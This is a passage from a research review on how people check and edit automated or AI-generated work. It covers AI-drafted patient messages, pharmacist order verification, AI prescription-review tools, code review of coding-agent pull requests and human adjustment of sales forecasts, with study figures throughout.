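There is some evidence that clinicians avoid faulty drafts. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians used 132. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, compared with 0.69 in the unused drafts. Clinicians seem to have rejected drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. Subtler faults, such as failing to send the patient for urgent care, made up a slightly larger share of the errors in the used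 drafts than in the unused ones.

That pattern would fit the misses in the simulation, but the evidence for it is weak. The used drafts contained only 36 errors, so a difference of about one percentage point could come from a single draft. An AI checker labelled the errors, and its labels fully matched a physician's for only half of 100 test messages. Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts before editing, so the figures do not show which of those errors clinicians fixed.

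Clinicians could miss a larger or smaller share of errors in daily work than in the simulation, where four of the 18 drafts (22%) contained a significant error. Hu and colleagues cite an oncology study, also a simulation, in which about 7% of drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. If dangerous drafts are that rare in practice, clinicians may check less carefully and miss more errors. But they may also miss fewer, because they may know the patient and a mistake has real consequences.

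Editing habits also vary by physician. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of AI-drafted visit notes, the average share of words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Twenty volunteers in one region cannot represent that range. None of the 23 studies in the review by Hu and colleagues gathered evidence from patients who had received AI-drafted replies during the pilots.

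## Hospital and pharmacy records of order verification

Clinicians can ignore an AI-drafted message and write their own, but pharmacists have less choice because a patient is waiting for the medicine. If they find a fault in a prescription, they have to correct it, ask the prescriber about it or refuse to supply the drug. Pharmacy software records many of the changes.

### What pharmacists may change

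A medication order names a drug and gives its dose, form, route (such as by mouth or into a vein), frequency and duration. A pharmacist verifies the order before the pharmacy supplies the drug. *Evaluation of Pharmacy Inquiries in Physician Order Reviews for Medication Safety* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works at a large teaching hospital in South Korea. The pharmacist checks whether the drug is right and whether the dose, frequency and duration suit the patient's illness and kidney function. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the doctor, recommends a change and records whether the doctor accepted it.

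Pharmacy staff can make some changes without asking the prescriber, mostly to the directions that tell patients how to take the drug. Prescribers often write these in shorthand, and staff might rewrite "1 p.o. q. day" as "take 1 tablet by mouth every day". Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Work effort, readability and quality of pharmacy transcription of patient directions* that staff can also fill some gaps from what they know about the drug. If the directions omit the route and the drug is a tablet, they can add "by mouth". But if the directions omit the dose, staff may have to ask, because knowing that the drug is a tablet doesn't tell them how many the prescriber intended.

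Staff also have to ask when a prescription contains conflicting instructions. According to *A Preliminary Scoping Review of the Impact of e-Prescribing on Pharmacists*, some prescribing software forces prescribers to pick a direction from a menu, even if it is not the one they intend. They then type the real instruction in a notes field, and the pharmacist receives both.

A hospital can approve certain changes to doctors' orders in advance. *A Methodological Assessment of Pharmacist Therapeutic Intervention Documentation (TID)* (Alwadie, Naeem and colleagues, 2021) describes such a rule at a hospital in Jeddah. Doctors there ordered potassium chloride as 40 units in 400 ml of fluid or 30 units in 300 ml. A committee allowed pharmacists to replace either with 35 units in 350 ml without asking the doctor. The concentration stays the same and the total amount changes by only 5 units. This substitution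 made up 577 of the 2,405 pharmacist interventions in the study's sample.

### Editing directions for patients

Zheng and colleagues compared the directions that prescribers sent with those on the printed labels for 529,990 electronic prescriptions that a US mail-order pharmacy handled in 2017 and 2018. Staff had edited 83.8% of the directions, with a median edit distance of 18 characters. Editing lowered the typical reading level required from that of a 16- to 18-year-old to that of a 9- or 10-year-old.

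In this study, edit distance is the fewest characters staff would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other. It measures how much typing an edit took, but not how much it mattered. Expanding "1 p.o. q. day" into the full sentence above has an edit distance of 29 and leaves the meaning unchanged. Changing "weekly" to "daily" has an edit distance of only 7, but it could kill a patient if the drug is methotrexate, which some patients take once a week.

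The researchers then checked a random sample of 966 directions for missing information, such as a dose or frequency, and for abbreviations and jargon.

| Directions in the sample | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a problem before editing | 497 (51.4%) |
| Had a problem that staff fully fixed | 395 (79.5% of the 497) |
| Had a problem before and after editing | 102 |
| Had a problem only after editing | 7 |
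| Had a problem after editing, in total | 109 (11.3%) |

Staff edited far more directions than had a problem. If the sample is typical, staff edited about a third of all directions even though they had none of these problems. Many of these edits were probably for house style, such as changing "by oral route" to "by mouth". The edit rate was lower in an English study cited by Zheng and colleagues, in which community pharmacists edited 21.9% of electronic prescriptions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the US rate may be higher because the US has many different prescribing systems.

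Staff introduced 34 new problems in the sample. Only seven directions went from sound to faulty, so the other new problems were in directions that were already faulty. Staff had particular trouble with directions to take a drug "as needed" that leave out the symptom, and directions to use it "as directed" that leave out where to find the instructions. The first fault appeared in 3.5% of directions before editing and 3.6% afterwards.

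The researchers checked whether directions were complete and clear, so the 34 new problems leave out some kinds of introduced error. For example, a clearly worded label with the wrong frequency could pass.

The researchers estimated that editing directions took a median of 6.64 seconds of typing per prescription, or about 11 hours a week for the whole pharmacy. They cite another study in which pharmacists took 6.07 minutes on average to correct a prescription that needed a call to the prescriber, a literature search or similar work. That is about 55 times as long, so staff have a strong reason to guess what a prescriber meant.

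Pharmacy staff seldom contact prescribers about prescriptions. For *Assessment of ePrescription quality* (2009), Åstrand, Montelius and colleagues observed three Swedish mail-order pharmacies for three weeks. According to Zheng and colleagues, staff there contacted the prescriber about 2.0% of new electronic prescriptions and 1.2% of others.

### When the prescriber has to agree

At a Korean hospital, 245 pharmacists recorded 128,188 inquiries to doctors over 14 years. In 58,630 of these, they recommended a change to prevent a possible problem with a drug. Doctors accepted 82.4% of the recommendations fully or in part.

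Some of the errors resemble the clinic's confusion of boxes with cases. In one, a doctor ordered 4.45 vials of an antibiotic instead of 4.45 grams. One vial contains 4.45 grams, so the order was for more than four times the intended dose. Doctors accepted 91.1% of recommendations to correct the unit, but only 63.9% of those about the route, such as switching a patient from an antibiotic drip to tablets, which depends more on judgment.

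Cho and colleagues do not report how many orders doctors changed and how many they stopped. They took a record of discontinuation in the hospital's software as a sign that the doctor had either changed or stopped the order. Grouping the twelve topics of inquiry by their likely remedy gives a rough idea of the split.

| Topic of the recommendation | Likely remedy | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
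| Dose, form, duration, route, unit or diluting fluid | Change the order | 45,274 | 82% |
| Duplicate, unnecessary or unsafe drug | Stop the order | 7,286 | 80% |
| Side effects, interactions or unsuitability for older patients | Either | 6,070 | 90% |

At least three-quarters of the recommendations were probably to change an order, and doctors accepted these about as often as those that were probably to stop a drug. A pharmacist who could only approve or reject orders would have had to block many treatments that needed just a different dose or form.

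The doctors turned down 10,335 recommendations, and most of those who did so told the pharmacist that the drug's benefit outweighed its risk. If the pharmacists had been able to change the orders themselves, they would have overruled these doctors, some of whom presumably knew something about the patient that the pharmacist did not. But in other cases the pharmacist was probably right and the error remained. The study did not cover patient outcomes, so it cannot show which was more common.

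Records of why a pharmacist changed an order can also be wrong. At the Jeddah hospital, pharmacists intervened in 14,144 of about 155,649 orders (9.1%) over three months and had to choose a reason for each intervention. When Alwadie and colleagues checked the sample, the recorded reason did not match the real one in 66.5% of cases. They blame "documentation fatigue". Pharmacists intervened about once every ten minutes, and at 1.5 minutes per report, the paperwork took nearly four hours a day.

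### Errors that pharmacists make

At a 1,000-bed hospital in London, pharmacists write most of the lists of medicines for patients to take home. A pharmacist starts from the patient's hospital orders, re-enters the ones to continue, and restarts any earlier medicines that doctors had paused. A doctor must then check and sign the list. If the doctor asks for a change and the pharmacist makes it, no second pharmacist checks the new version.

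*The incidence and severity of errors in pharmacist-written discharge medication orders* (Onatade, Sawieres and colleagues, 2017) audited 4,258 orders written by 51 pharmacists. The researchers compared each patient's list of discharge orders with the patient's medication history, hospital drug chart and signed discharge document, and found ten errors (0.2% of orders). Nine of the ten were omissions, such as an asthma inhaler that a child had used before and during a hospital stay. In the tenth, a patient who was already taking one antibiotic was given a second without a clear reason.

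Omissions are easy to overlook, as with the sentences that the AI wrongly deleted from the eye doctors' answers. Someone who reads the finished list without the patient's records might not notice that the inhaler is missing.

Other British studies have found errors in 6% to 9% of discharge orders written by doctors, but the comparison is not quite fair because some of those hospitals used paper, while the London hospital had an electronic system. Onatade and colleagues also could not detect mistakes that someone corrected before the pharmacist printed the list. Still, the audit is good evidence that trained staff with the right records can rewrite a long list with few errors.

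Pharmacists seem to make more mistakes when they are busy. Pharmacy Times reports on a study of 1,887,751 orders verified by 50 pharmacists at a Houston medical centre. The study compared reported errors with the number of orders verified per shift.

| Orders verified in the shift | Errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 2.58 |
| 201 to 400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

A busier shift includes more orders that could go wrong, so some increase in errors is inevitable. If each check were equally reliable, twice as many orders would lead to about twice as many errors. The rate more than tripled between the first two rows, which suggests that the checks became less reliable.

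The evidence is limited because it comes from voluntary reports, which covered only 92 errors, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders, and could not include errors that nobody noticed. Busy pharmacists may also have had less time to file reports, so the true increase could be steeper. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing shifts than for estimating how many errors pharmacists miss.

### Errors from changing an existing order

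Doctors also introduce errors when they modify orders in hospital software. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 35,322 orders at an Australian children's hospital. Pharmacists on the research team found 1,315 errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. They judged that the design or use of the software had contributed to 428 of these, and editing orders was one of the four most common causes.

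Many hospital orders start from a template that the doctor adjusts. In one example, a doctor chose a template for an intravenous anti-nausea drug and changed the route to oral, but left in a comment to infuse the drug over 15 minutes. The doctor changed one part of the order without updating another that depended on it, as when someone changes the number of cases of gloves but not the delivery lorry.

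*Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) includes several kinds of editing error in its classification. Doctors may make a mistake in the dose calculator or forget to change a default time or date. They may use the wrong command, for example by reordering a drug they meant to stop. They can also introduce a new error while correcting an earlier one.

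Another error happens when two doctors have the same patient's record open. If one changes an order, the other won't see the change until they refresh the screen, and may order the same drug again. An AI agent and its reviewer could have the same problem if both can change a purchase order.

These errors persisted with experience. Software-related errors of all kinds fell from 1.47 per 100 orders just after the hospital introduced electronic prescribing to 0.87 a year later. After four years the rate was 1.11, not significantly different from the initial rate. A year after that, the researchers re-entered the faulty orders in the hospital's system, which offered a warning or other help for only about a third of them.

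### Orders withdrawn and quickly re-entered

Errors that people correct within minutes rarely appear in voluntary reports, but they leave traces in the software's records. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) used these traces to find orders placed for the wrong patient. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts orders that a clinician places for one patient, withdraws within 10 minutes, and places for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

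Researchers test such a measure by phoning the clinicians soon afterwards and asking what happened. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, report that at least 76% of the wrong-patient cases the measure detects are real errors. The interviews can also correct assumptions about why errors happen. Interruptions explained 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, while clicking on the name next to the right one, which many people had thought was the cause, explained only 10.6%.

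*A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to other mistakes. For example, if a clinician withdraws an order and re-enters it for the same patient with a different dose, the first dose was probably wrong. In one year, clinicians in a large New York health system placed 21.4 million orders and withdrew 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. They re-entered 112,114 of the withdrawn orders for the same patient with a changed detail, and 11,537 for a different patient.

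The time limits involve a trade-off, as the measure for wrong frequencies shows.

| Time to withdraw | Time to re-enter | Cases confirmed as errors | Cases found in 6.2 million orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 72 of 80 (90%) | 5,643 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 98 of 116 (84%) | 8,560 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 130 of 151 (86%) | 13,186 |

The longest window finds more than twice as many cases as the shortest, and a nearly equal share of them are real errors. Having many cases helps researchers test changes to the software. One trial used the wrong-patient measure on 12.1 million orders and found no benefit from limiting clinicians to one open patient record at a time, although national guidance had recommended this limit.

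Some quick changes don't correct errors. A new test result may arrive, or the pharmacy may not stock the exact dose. A change from 29 to 30 units of insulin may be for convenience, while a change from 3 to 30 is probably a correction. Researchers can exclude some harmless cases, such as a 40 mg order that a clinician replaces with two of 20 mg.

Retract-and-reorder cannot detect errors that nobody notices, so it does not measure how many errors reach patients. It also counts only corrections that clinicians make to their own orders. Spector and colleagues suggest extending it to cases where one clinician replaces another's order, such as when a supervisor corrects a trainee. Those cases would be closer to a manager editing an AI agent's proposal.

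### AI suggestions for pharmacy staff

Amazon Pharmacy uses AI to help with the kind of rewriting that Zheng and colleagues studied. Technicians there type out the prescriber's directions in a standard form, and a pharmacist checks the result and sends back anything wrong. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called MEDIC that suggests the wording to the technician. It uses a small language model to pick out the dose, frequency and other details, then assembles the direction by fixed rules. If a detail is missing or conflicts with a drug database, MEDIC makes no suggestion.

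The researchers compared MEDIC with other models on 1,200 prescriptions. A model trained on 1.5 million past directions made 50% more errors than MEDIC overall, but 42% fewer on the roughly 80% of prescriptions where MEDIC made a suggestion. MEDIC's overall advantage therefore came from leaving the hardest cases to the technician. A version of Claude with ten examples in its instructions made 4.4 times as many errors as MEDIC. One of Claude's errors added a bedtime dose of insulin that could have been lethal. Current models are much stronger than the ones in this test.

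When Amazon began using MEDIC, pharmacists sent back 33% fewer directions with errors than under the previous system. Technicians adopted its suggestions 28.5% more often and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they adopted. These results are encouraging, but the study counted only errors that pharmacists caught. If the neater text made pharmacists less careful, they would also have sent back fewer directions. The company did not publish the underlying error rates.

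MEDIC also checks what the technician types. It extracts the details from the prescriber's and technician's versions and warns the technician if they differ. Because it compares meaning instead of characters, it can ignore the expansion of "1 p.o. q. day" but flag a change from "weekly" to "daily". In a test on past errors, it flagged 95.1%. Pais and colleagues acknowledge that its performance differed in daily use but do not give a figure.

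Other AI tools review the prescription itself. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one at a hospital in Shanghai. Two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 past prescriptions, 62 of which an expert panel had judged inappropriate. Each prescription had one review with the AI's help and one without. The AI described any problem it found, cited evidence from the drug's package insert and recommended an action, which the pharmacist could accept, revise or dismiss.

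| | Pharmacist alone | AI alone | Pharmacist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate prescriptions caught | 34 of 62 | 62 of 62 | 61 of 62 |
| Appropriate prescriptions wrongly flagged | 9 of 151 | 15 of 151 | 5 of 151 |

The pharmacists were much more accurate with the AI's help and took about half as long. They dismissed 10 of its 15 false alarms, accepted the other five, and overruled one correct warning. False alarms would matter more where prescribing errors are rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions were inappropriate and the same rates applied, the AI would wrongly flag about 94 of the other 950, and pharmacists would accept about 31 of those false alarms.

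The AI also made false statements about drugs, such as inventing an interaction or recommending the wrong dose. This happened with 19.7% of prescriptions when it relied on its training alone and with 4.7% when it received the package inserts.

The AI caught all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the study could not test whether pharmacists would notice an error the AI missed. The researchers warn that busy pharmacists may look less closely at prescriptions the AI has not flagged, and they recommend auditing those prescriptions regularly.

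## Code review records

Programmers, like pharmacists, check each other's work before it takes effect. Code review software can keep every version of a proposed change, so researchers can compare the first version with the one that took effect.

A project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that holds the code and its history. A programmer saves each set of changes as a commit. To get commits into the shared code, the programmer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed changes line by line. The project's maintainers can then merge the request, which adds the commits to the shared code, or close it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of this arrangement to the 2008 launch of GitHub, a code-hosting website.

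### Three ways to change a pull request

A reviewer can edit code indirectly by leaving a comment that asks for a change, such as handling a missing file. The author then has to work out what the reviewer meant and write the code, and the reviewer has to check the result.

Since 2018, reviewers on GitHub have also been able to write a suggested change that replaces particular lines. The code's author can apply it with a click, alter it first or ignore it. The reviewer writes the exact code, as in a direct edit, but it takes effect only if the author agrees. *Understanding the Impact of GitHub Suggested Changes on Recommendations between Developers* (Brown and Parnin, 2020) surveyed 43 programmers who had made or received suggestions. One respondent pointed out that authors may misunderstand a reviewer who can only describe a change in words.

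A reviewer with the required permission can also edit the pull request directly by adding their own commit, without the author's agreement.

Partial approval is awkward because a pull request merges as a whole. A reviewer who wants only part of it has to remove the rest or ask the author to split the request.

### What reviewers suggest

Brown and Parnin collected 17,712 suggestions from 22 GitHub projects and sorted a random sample of 100 suggestions by type. In *How Do Developers Use Code Suggestions in Pull Request Reviews?*, Bouraffa, Pham and Maalej (2025) also sorted suggestions by type, using 1,775 that came with a written comment.

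| What the suggestion changed | Brown and Parnin | Bouraffa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, readability or efficiency | 34% | 48.5% |
| Documentation, code comments or spelling | 36% | 26.4% |
| Formatting or style | 14% | 17.1% |
| A fault in the code | 16% | 8.0% |

Most suggestions therefore made the code easier to understand and maintain, and few corrected its behavior. Brown and Parnin cite two older studies with similar findings about code review in general. Mäntylä and colleagues found that the most common defects reviewers identified were problems with understanding and maintaining the code. Beller and colleagues found that documentation changes were the most frequent fix in open-source projects.

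The share of fixes may be somewhat too low. Suggestions suit short replacements, while a serious fault may need changes in several files, which a reviewer would more likely request in a comment. Bouraffa and colleagues also excluded 557 suggestions because their two coders disagreed about the type. For 154 of these, one coder chose improvement and the other chose fix. Counting all 154 as fixes would raise the share only to about 13%.

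Code authors applied 59.6% of the suggestions that Brown and Parnin collected, though nearly half came from a single project. For ordinary comments that contained code, the rate was only 0.9%. This gap is misleadingly large because Brown and Parnin counted a recommendation as accepted only if the same code appeared in a later commit, which excluded cases where an author followed the advice but wrote the code differently.

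The two studies disagree about whether pull requests with suggested code are merged more often. Brown and Parnin found that projects merged 69.4% of pull requests in which a reviewer had proposed code and 69.3% of the others. In the projects that Bouraffa and colleagues studied, the rates were 76.2% with suggestions and 65.7% without. Suggestions may not have caused that difference, since reviewers may prefer to spend time on requests they expect to merge.

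Both studies found that requests with suggestions took longer. In the first, the median time to merge was 5.0 days when a reviewer had proposed code and 1.1 days otherwise. But the requests with suggestions were also bigger, with a median of 133 changed lines compared with 26, and half of the requests without suggestions had no review comments on the code. Bouraffa and colleagues adjusted for size, the number of comments and the author's role, and still found that requests with suggestions took about 104 hours longer. Their model explained only 7% of the variation in time, so it leaves out much of what delays a request.

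### Agents' pull requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests that developers created with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between February and April 2025. It compares them with 567 pull requests that the same developers made in the same projects without the agent.

| Outcome | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Merged with a single commit | 261 (46%) | 302 (53%) |
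| Merged after further commits | 214 (38%) | 214 (38%) |
| Closed without merging | 92 (16%) | 51 (9%) |

Projects merged 83.8% of the agent requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Among merged requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the humans' had a single commit, a difference that was not statistically significant. In each group, 214 requests merged after further commits, so the agent requests did worse because more of them failed, not because more needed revision.

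With veto-only review, maintainers could only have accepted or rejected the first version of each of those 214 agent requests. Both options would often have been bad, because 102 of the requests received at least one bug fix before merging. Those 102 made up nearly one in five of all the agent requests.

In one case, the agent's code only gave a warning when it failed to read or write a file. A later commit made the program stop so it would not carry on with damaged data. Other revisions made related changes that the agent had missed, such as deleting a section of the installation instructions that no longer matched the code. Documentation changes appeared in 29.0% of the revised requests, restructuring in 27.1% and style changes in 23.4%.

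Bug fixes were much more common here than among reviewers' suggestions, but the two figures measure different things. Watanabe and colleagues counted a request if any later commit fixed a bug, and authors may have made some of those commits to finish their work rather than to respond to a reviewer.

Maintainers closed 92 agent requests, 59 of them without explanation. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the project had solved the problem another way. Only four of the 92 closures clearly concerned technical faults, such as breaking the user interface. This suggests that maintainers mostly reject changes they don't want and revise changes that are wanted but flawed, though the reasons for the unexplained closures could contradict this.

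One maintainer also closed a large request in favour of smaller ones that would be easier to review. In a sample of merged requests, 40% of those from the agent combined several purposes, compared with 12% of those from humans. The lack of partial approval is therefore more of a problem for agents' work.

### Why one commit does not mean "unedited"

A pull request with a single commit may still contain human edits. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may change the agent's code before they first commit it. A developer can also combine several commits into one, which hides the versions in between. One reviewer in Brown and Parnin's survey wanted to be able to do this with suggestions, because separate commits did not fit the team's workflow.

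Conversely, further commits may contain no human edits. Claude was a co-author of 298 of the 873 later commits in the revised requests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) covers 6,774 merged requests from five coding agents in popular projects. This part of its analysis excludes OpenAI's Codex, whose commits appear under the developer's name. The other agents' requests had a median of three commits, but 54.1% contained only commits by the agent. A person may have edited these indirectly by telling the agent what to change, or the agent may have saved its work in stages, and counting commits cannot distinguish the two.

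Counting deleted lines can miss human edits. *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?* (Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues, 2026) found 119 cases in which a person changed a file after an agent had worked on it in a documentation request. In 41 of them (34.5%), the person deleted nothing. But the researchers counted only deletions, so a person who added a missing safety warning would appear to have left the agent's text alone.

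### Who reviews agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) looked for recorded reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub and also compared agent and human pull requests within the same projects.

| Recorded review | All agent requests | Agent requests, shared projects | Human requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
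| By AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| With at least one person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

Overall, 84% of agent requests had no recorded human review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues give this share as 61.4%, but that figure covers only requests with no review of any kind. In projects that received requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed agents' code about as often as humans' code. The low overall rate of human review therefore seems to be due more to which projects the agents worked in than to reviewers ignoring agents.

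Duma and colleagues count a request as unreviewed if a maintainer reads and merges it without leaving a comment, so these figures miss some human oversight. They also count a comment that says only "thanks" as human review, which inflates the figures.

In the shared projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on humans' requests. Across all the agent requests, the share was 28.4%.

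That percentage is only a rough measure of indirect editing. The researchers used a program to search for an AI tool's name together with a command such as "fix" or "update". It would miss a request like "rename this variable" that didn't name the agent, even if the agent then made the change. It would also count commands that ask for no edit, such as telling an AI reviewer to run again.

Steering an agent also takes effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers said they were more willing to review an agent's request if it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility for it. They were more likely to postpone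 or reject requests that lacked these. An option to edit is of little use if reviewers aren't willing to spend the time needed to work out what the code is meant to do.

AI can also edit human-written code in response to reviewers' comments. Rahman and colleagues cite a report that developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of reviewers' comments.

### Fixes after merging

Some errors are found only after a project has merged the code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later bug fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days, and found a possible fix for 22.9% of merged agent requests. Two of the researchers and an AI model then judged whether each fix corrected the earlier change, which reduced the figure to 4.5%. Counting every later fix to the same files would therefore have given a rate about five times as high.

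Agents' code needed fixing more often than people's. Over the same period, 3.7% of agent requests and 2.3% of human requests received a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true error rates are higher for both, since the study could not include bugs that nobody noticed or that took longer than 30 days to fix. The agents date from the first half of 2025 or slightly earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

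Agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to code they had written themselves, people opened 27.4%, and other agents or bots opened the rest. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own job. But the records show who submitted a fix, not who found the bug. If a developer noticed a bug and told the agent to correct it, the data would show an agent fixing its own work.

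### Bugs that reviewers introduce

A reviewer's edit can also break code that worked. One suggestion collected by Bouraffa and colleagues renamed a variable from "addrKnown" to "m_addr_known" to follow the project's naming style. Every other line that uses the old name has to change too, or the program will not compile. This is the same kind of linked change as the gender of an adjective in a translation or the delivery lorry in the clinic's order.

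Programmers have an advantage here because many projects automatically build and test each new version, so a half-finished renaming would fail at once. But if a reviewer changes "less than" to "at most" by mistake, the program still compiles, and the tests catch the error only if one of them covers the case where the two values are equal.

None of these studies measured how often changes made during review introduce bugs. Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues (2023) came close in *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes*. They registered a plan to record many details of how bugs entered two large projects, Nova and Elasticsearch, including whether the review had led to changes in the files that contained the bug. They have since reported on 71 changes that introduced a bug and 71 that apparently did not.

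That detail does not show whether the review caused the bug. The reviewer may have asked for a change at the top of a file when the bug was at the bottom, or may have missed an error that was already there. To tell missed errors from introduced ones, researchers would have to check whether the faulty lines were in the first version of the pull request or appeared during review. Projects that keep every version have the data for this check, but projects that combine commits may have lost it.

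One piece of indirect evidence comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, who compared merged agent requests within the same project and adjusted for the number of files. A request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix later. Some of the extra commits may have introduced the bugs, but it is at least as likely that difficult changes both need more commits and contain more bugs. The finding is therefore not an argument against revising code.

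### Approving the edited version

If a reviewer approves a pull request and then adds a commit to fix another fault, the approval was for the earlier version, and only the reviewer has seen the new one. Older methods of code review dealt with this by checking every correction. In the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, according to Kamalı and colleagues, no code could pass until someone had verified all the rework against a checklist.

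GitHub projects can turn on two rules for commits added to a proposal. The first cancels existing approvals when someone adds a commit that changes the proposed code. The second requires someone other than the person who added the latest commits to approve them.

The first rule cancels the reviewer's approval, but the reviewer can then approve the new version, including their own edit. The second rule prevents this. If the reviewer added the last commit, a third person must provide the missing approval, because the second rule excludes the reviewer and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

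In a small project, there may be no third person to approve a reviewer's edit. Even in a large one, a reviewer may leave a minor fault alone to avoid starting the approval again. Some purchasing rules reduce this problem by exempting small changes from renewed approval, as the next section explains. Such an exemption is harder to apply safely to code, because changing a single character can matter more than rewriting a page of documentation.

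A suggested change avoids much of the problem. The reviewer writes the replacement, but the author commits it with a click, so the author counts as the person who added it and the reviewer can approve the result. Two people have then seen the edit, although the author may have clicked without much thought.

Agents complicate the second rule because it depends on which account made the commit. Codex commits under the developer's name, so the developer who requested a change counts as its author and cannot approve it. If an agent commits under its own account, the same developer may count as an independent reviewer unless the project has a further rule. The developer can then check whether the agent followed the instruction, but nobody has checked whether the instruction was right.

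## Records from purchasing, expense claims and treatment approval

Code review records rarely show whether an edit made a program better. Edits to sales forecasts are easier to check. If a planner changes a forecast from 500 units to 600, the company soon learns how many units it sold and which number was closer.

### Planners who change demand forecasts

Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product and let staff called demand planners change the forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of them, the planners' changes made forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was also much more likely to improve it than raising it.

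*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail. Three of the companies made medicines, food or household products and forecast monthly. The fourth, a retailer, forecast weekly. The companies' software extrapolated from past sales, so it did not account for coming promotions or changes in the weather. Staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales met to review the forecasts and agree changes. The manufacturers edited between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer edited 14% for one group of products and 8% for another.

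The table shows the median error as a percentage of actual sales. A change was in the wrong direction if, for example, the planners raised a forecast and sales were below the software's original number.

| Type of change | Error before | Error after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, forecast raised | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, forecast lowered | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |
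| Retailer, forecast raised | 21.2% | 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, forecast lowered | 25.0% | 20.9% | 21% |

The manufacturers' increases look better in this table than they were. The median error fell, but the mean error rose from 29.1% to 39.6% because a few of the increases were badly wrong.

When the retailer's staff raised the software's sales forecasts, they doubled the median error. Those forecasts had not been too low, and staff typically raised them by about a third. They did this partly because they often confused the forecast with a decision about how much to stock. Someone who wants spare stock will enter a number above expected sales, which counts as an error when accuracy is measured. The retailer's figures therefore reflect this confusion as well as poor judgment.

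The researchers split the changes by size into a larger and a smaller half. The manufacturers' planners chose the right direction for 74% of the larger increases and 55% of the smaller ones. At the retailer, the figures were 61% and 36%, so its smaller increases did worse than chance. The researchers suggest that planners make small changes when they are unsure of their information.

Forbidding small changes may not make companies' forecasts more accurate. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the changes in data they had held back for testing, accuracy barely improved anywhere and often got worse. For the manufacturers' lowered forecasts, the mean error rose from 29.8% to 36.0%. Many of the small reductions had been in the right direction but not large enough.

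Halving every increase worked better, cutting the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. But halving the reductions raised the mean error at the manufacturers from 29.8% to 49.3%. The limits in the laboratory experiments applied equally to increases and reductions, which would have been a bad rule for these companies.

The planners do not seem to have learned much from their mistakes. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast just after a change in the wrong direction, 43% of those increases were wrong as well. Three of the four companies had software with a field for recording the reason for a change, but planners used it too inconsistently to be able to explain their past changes from it.

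The forecasting software in this study was so crude that, at the retailer, repeating the last period's sales would have been more accurate. Better forecasts leave less for people to correct. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million AI forecasts for a large European retailer and found no average gain in accuracy from planners' changes. Large reductions were again more accurate than large increases, but planners made fewer of them.

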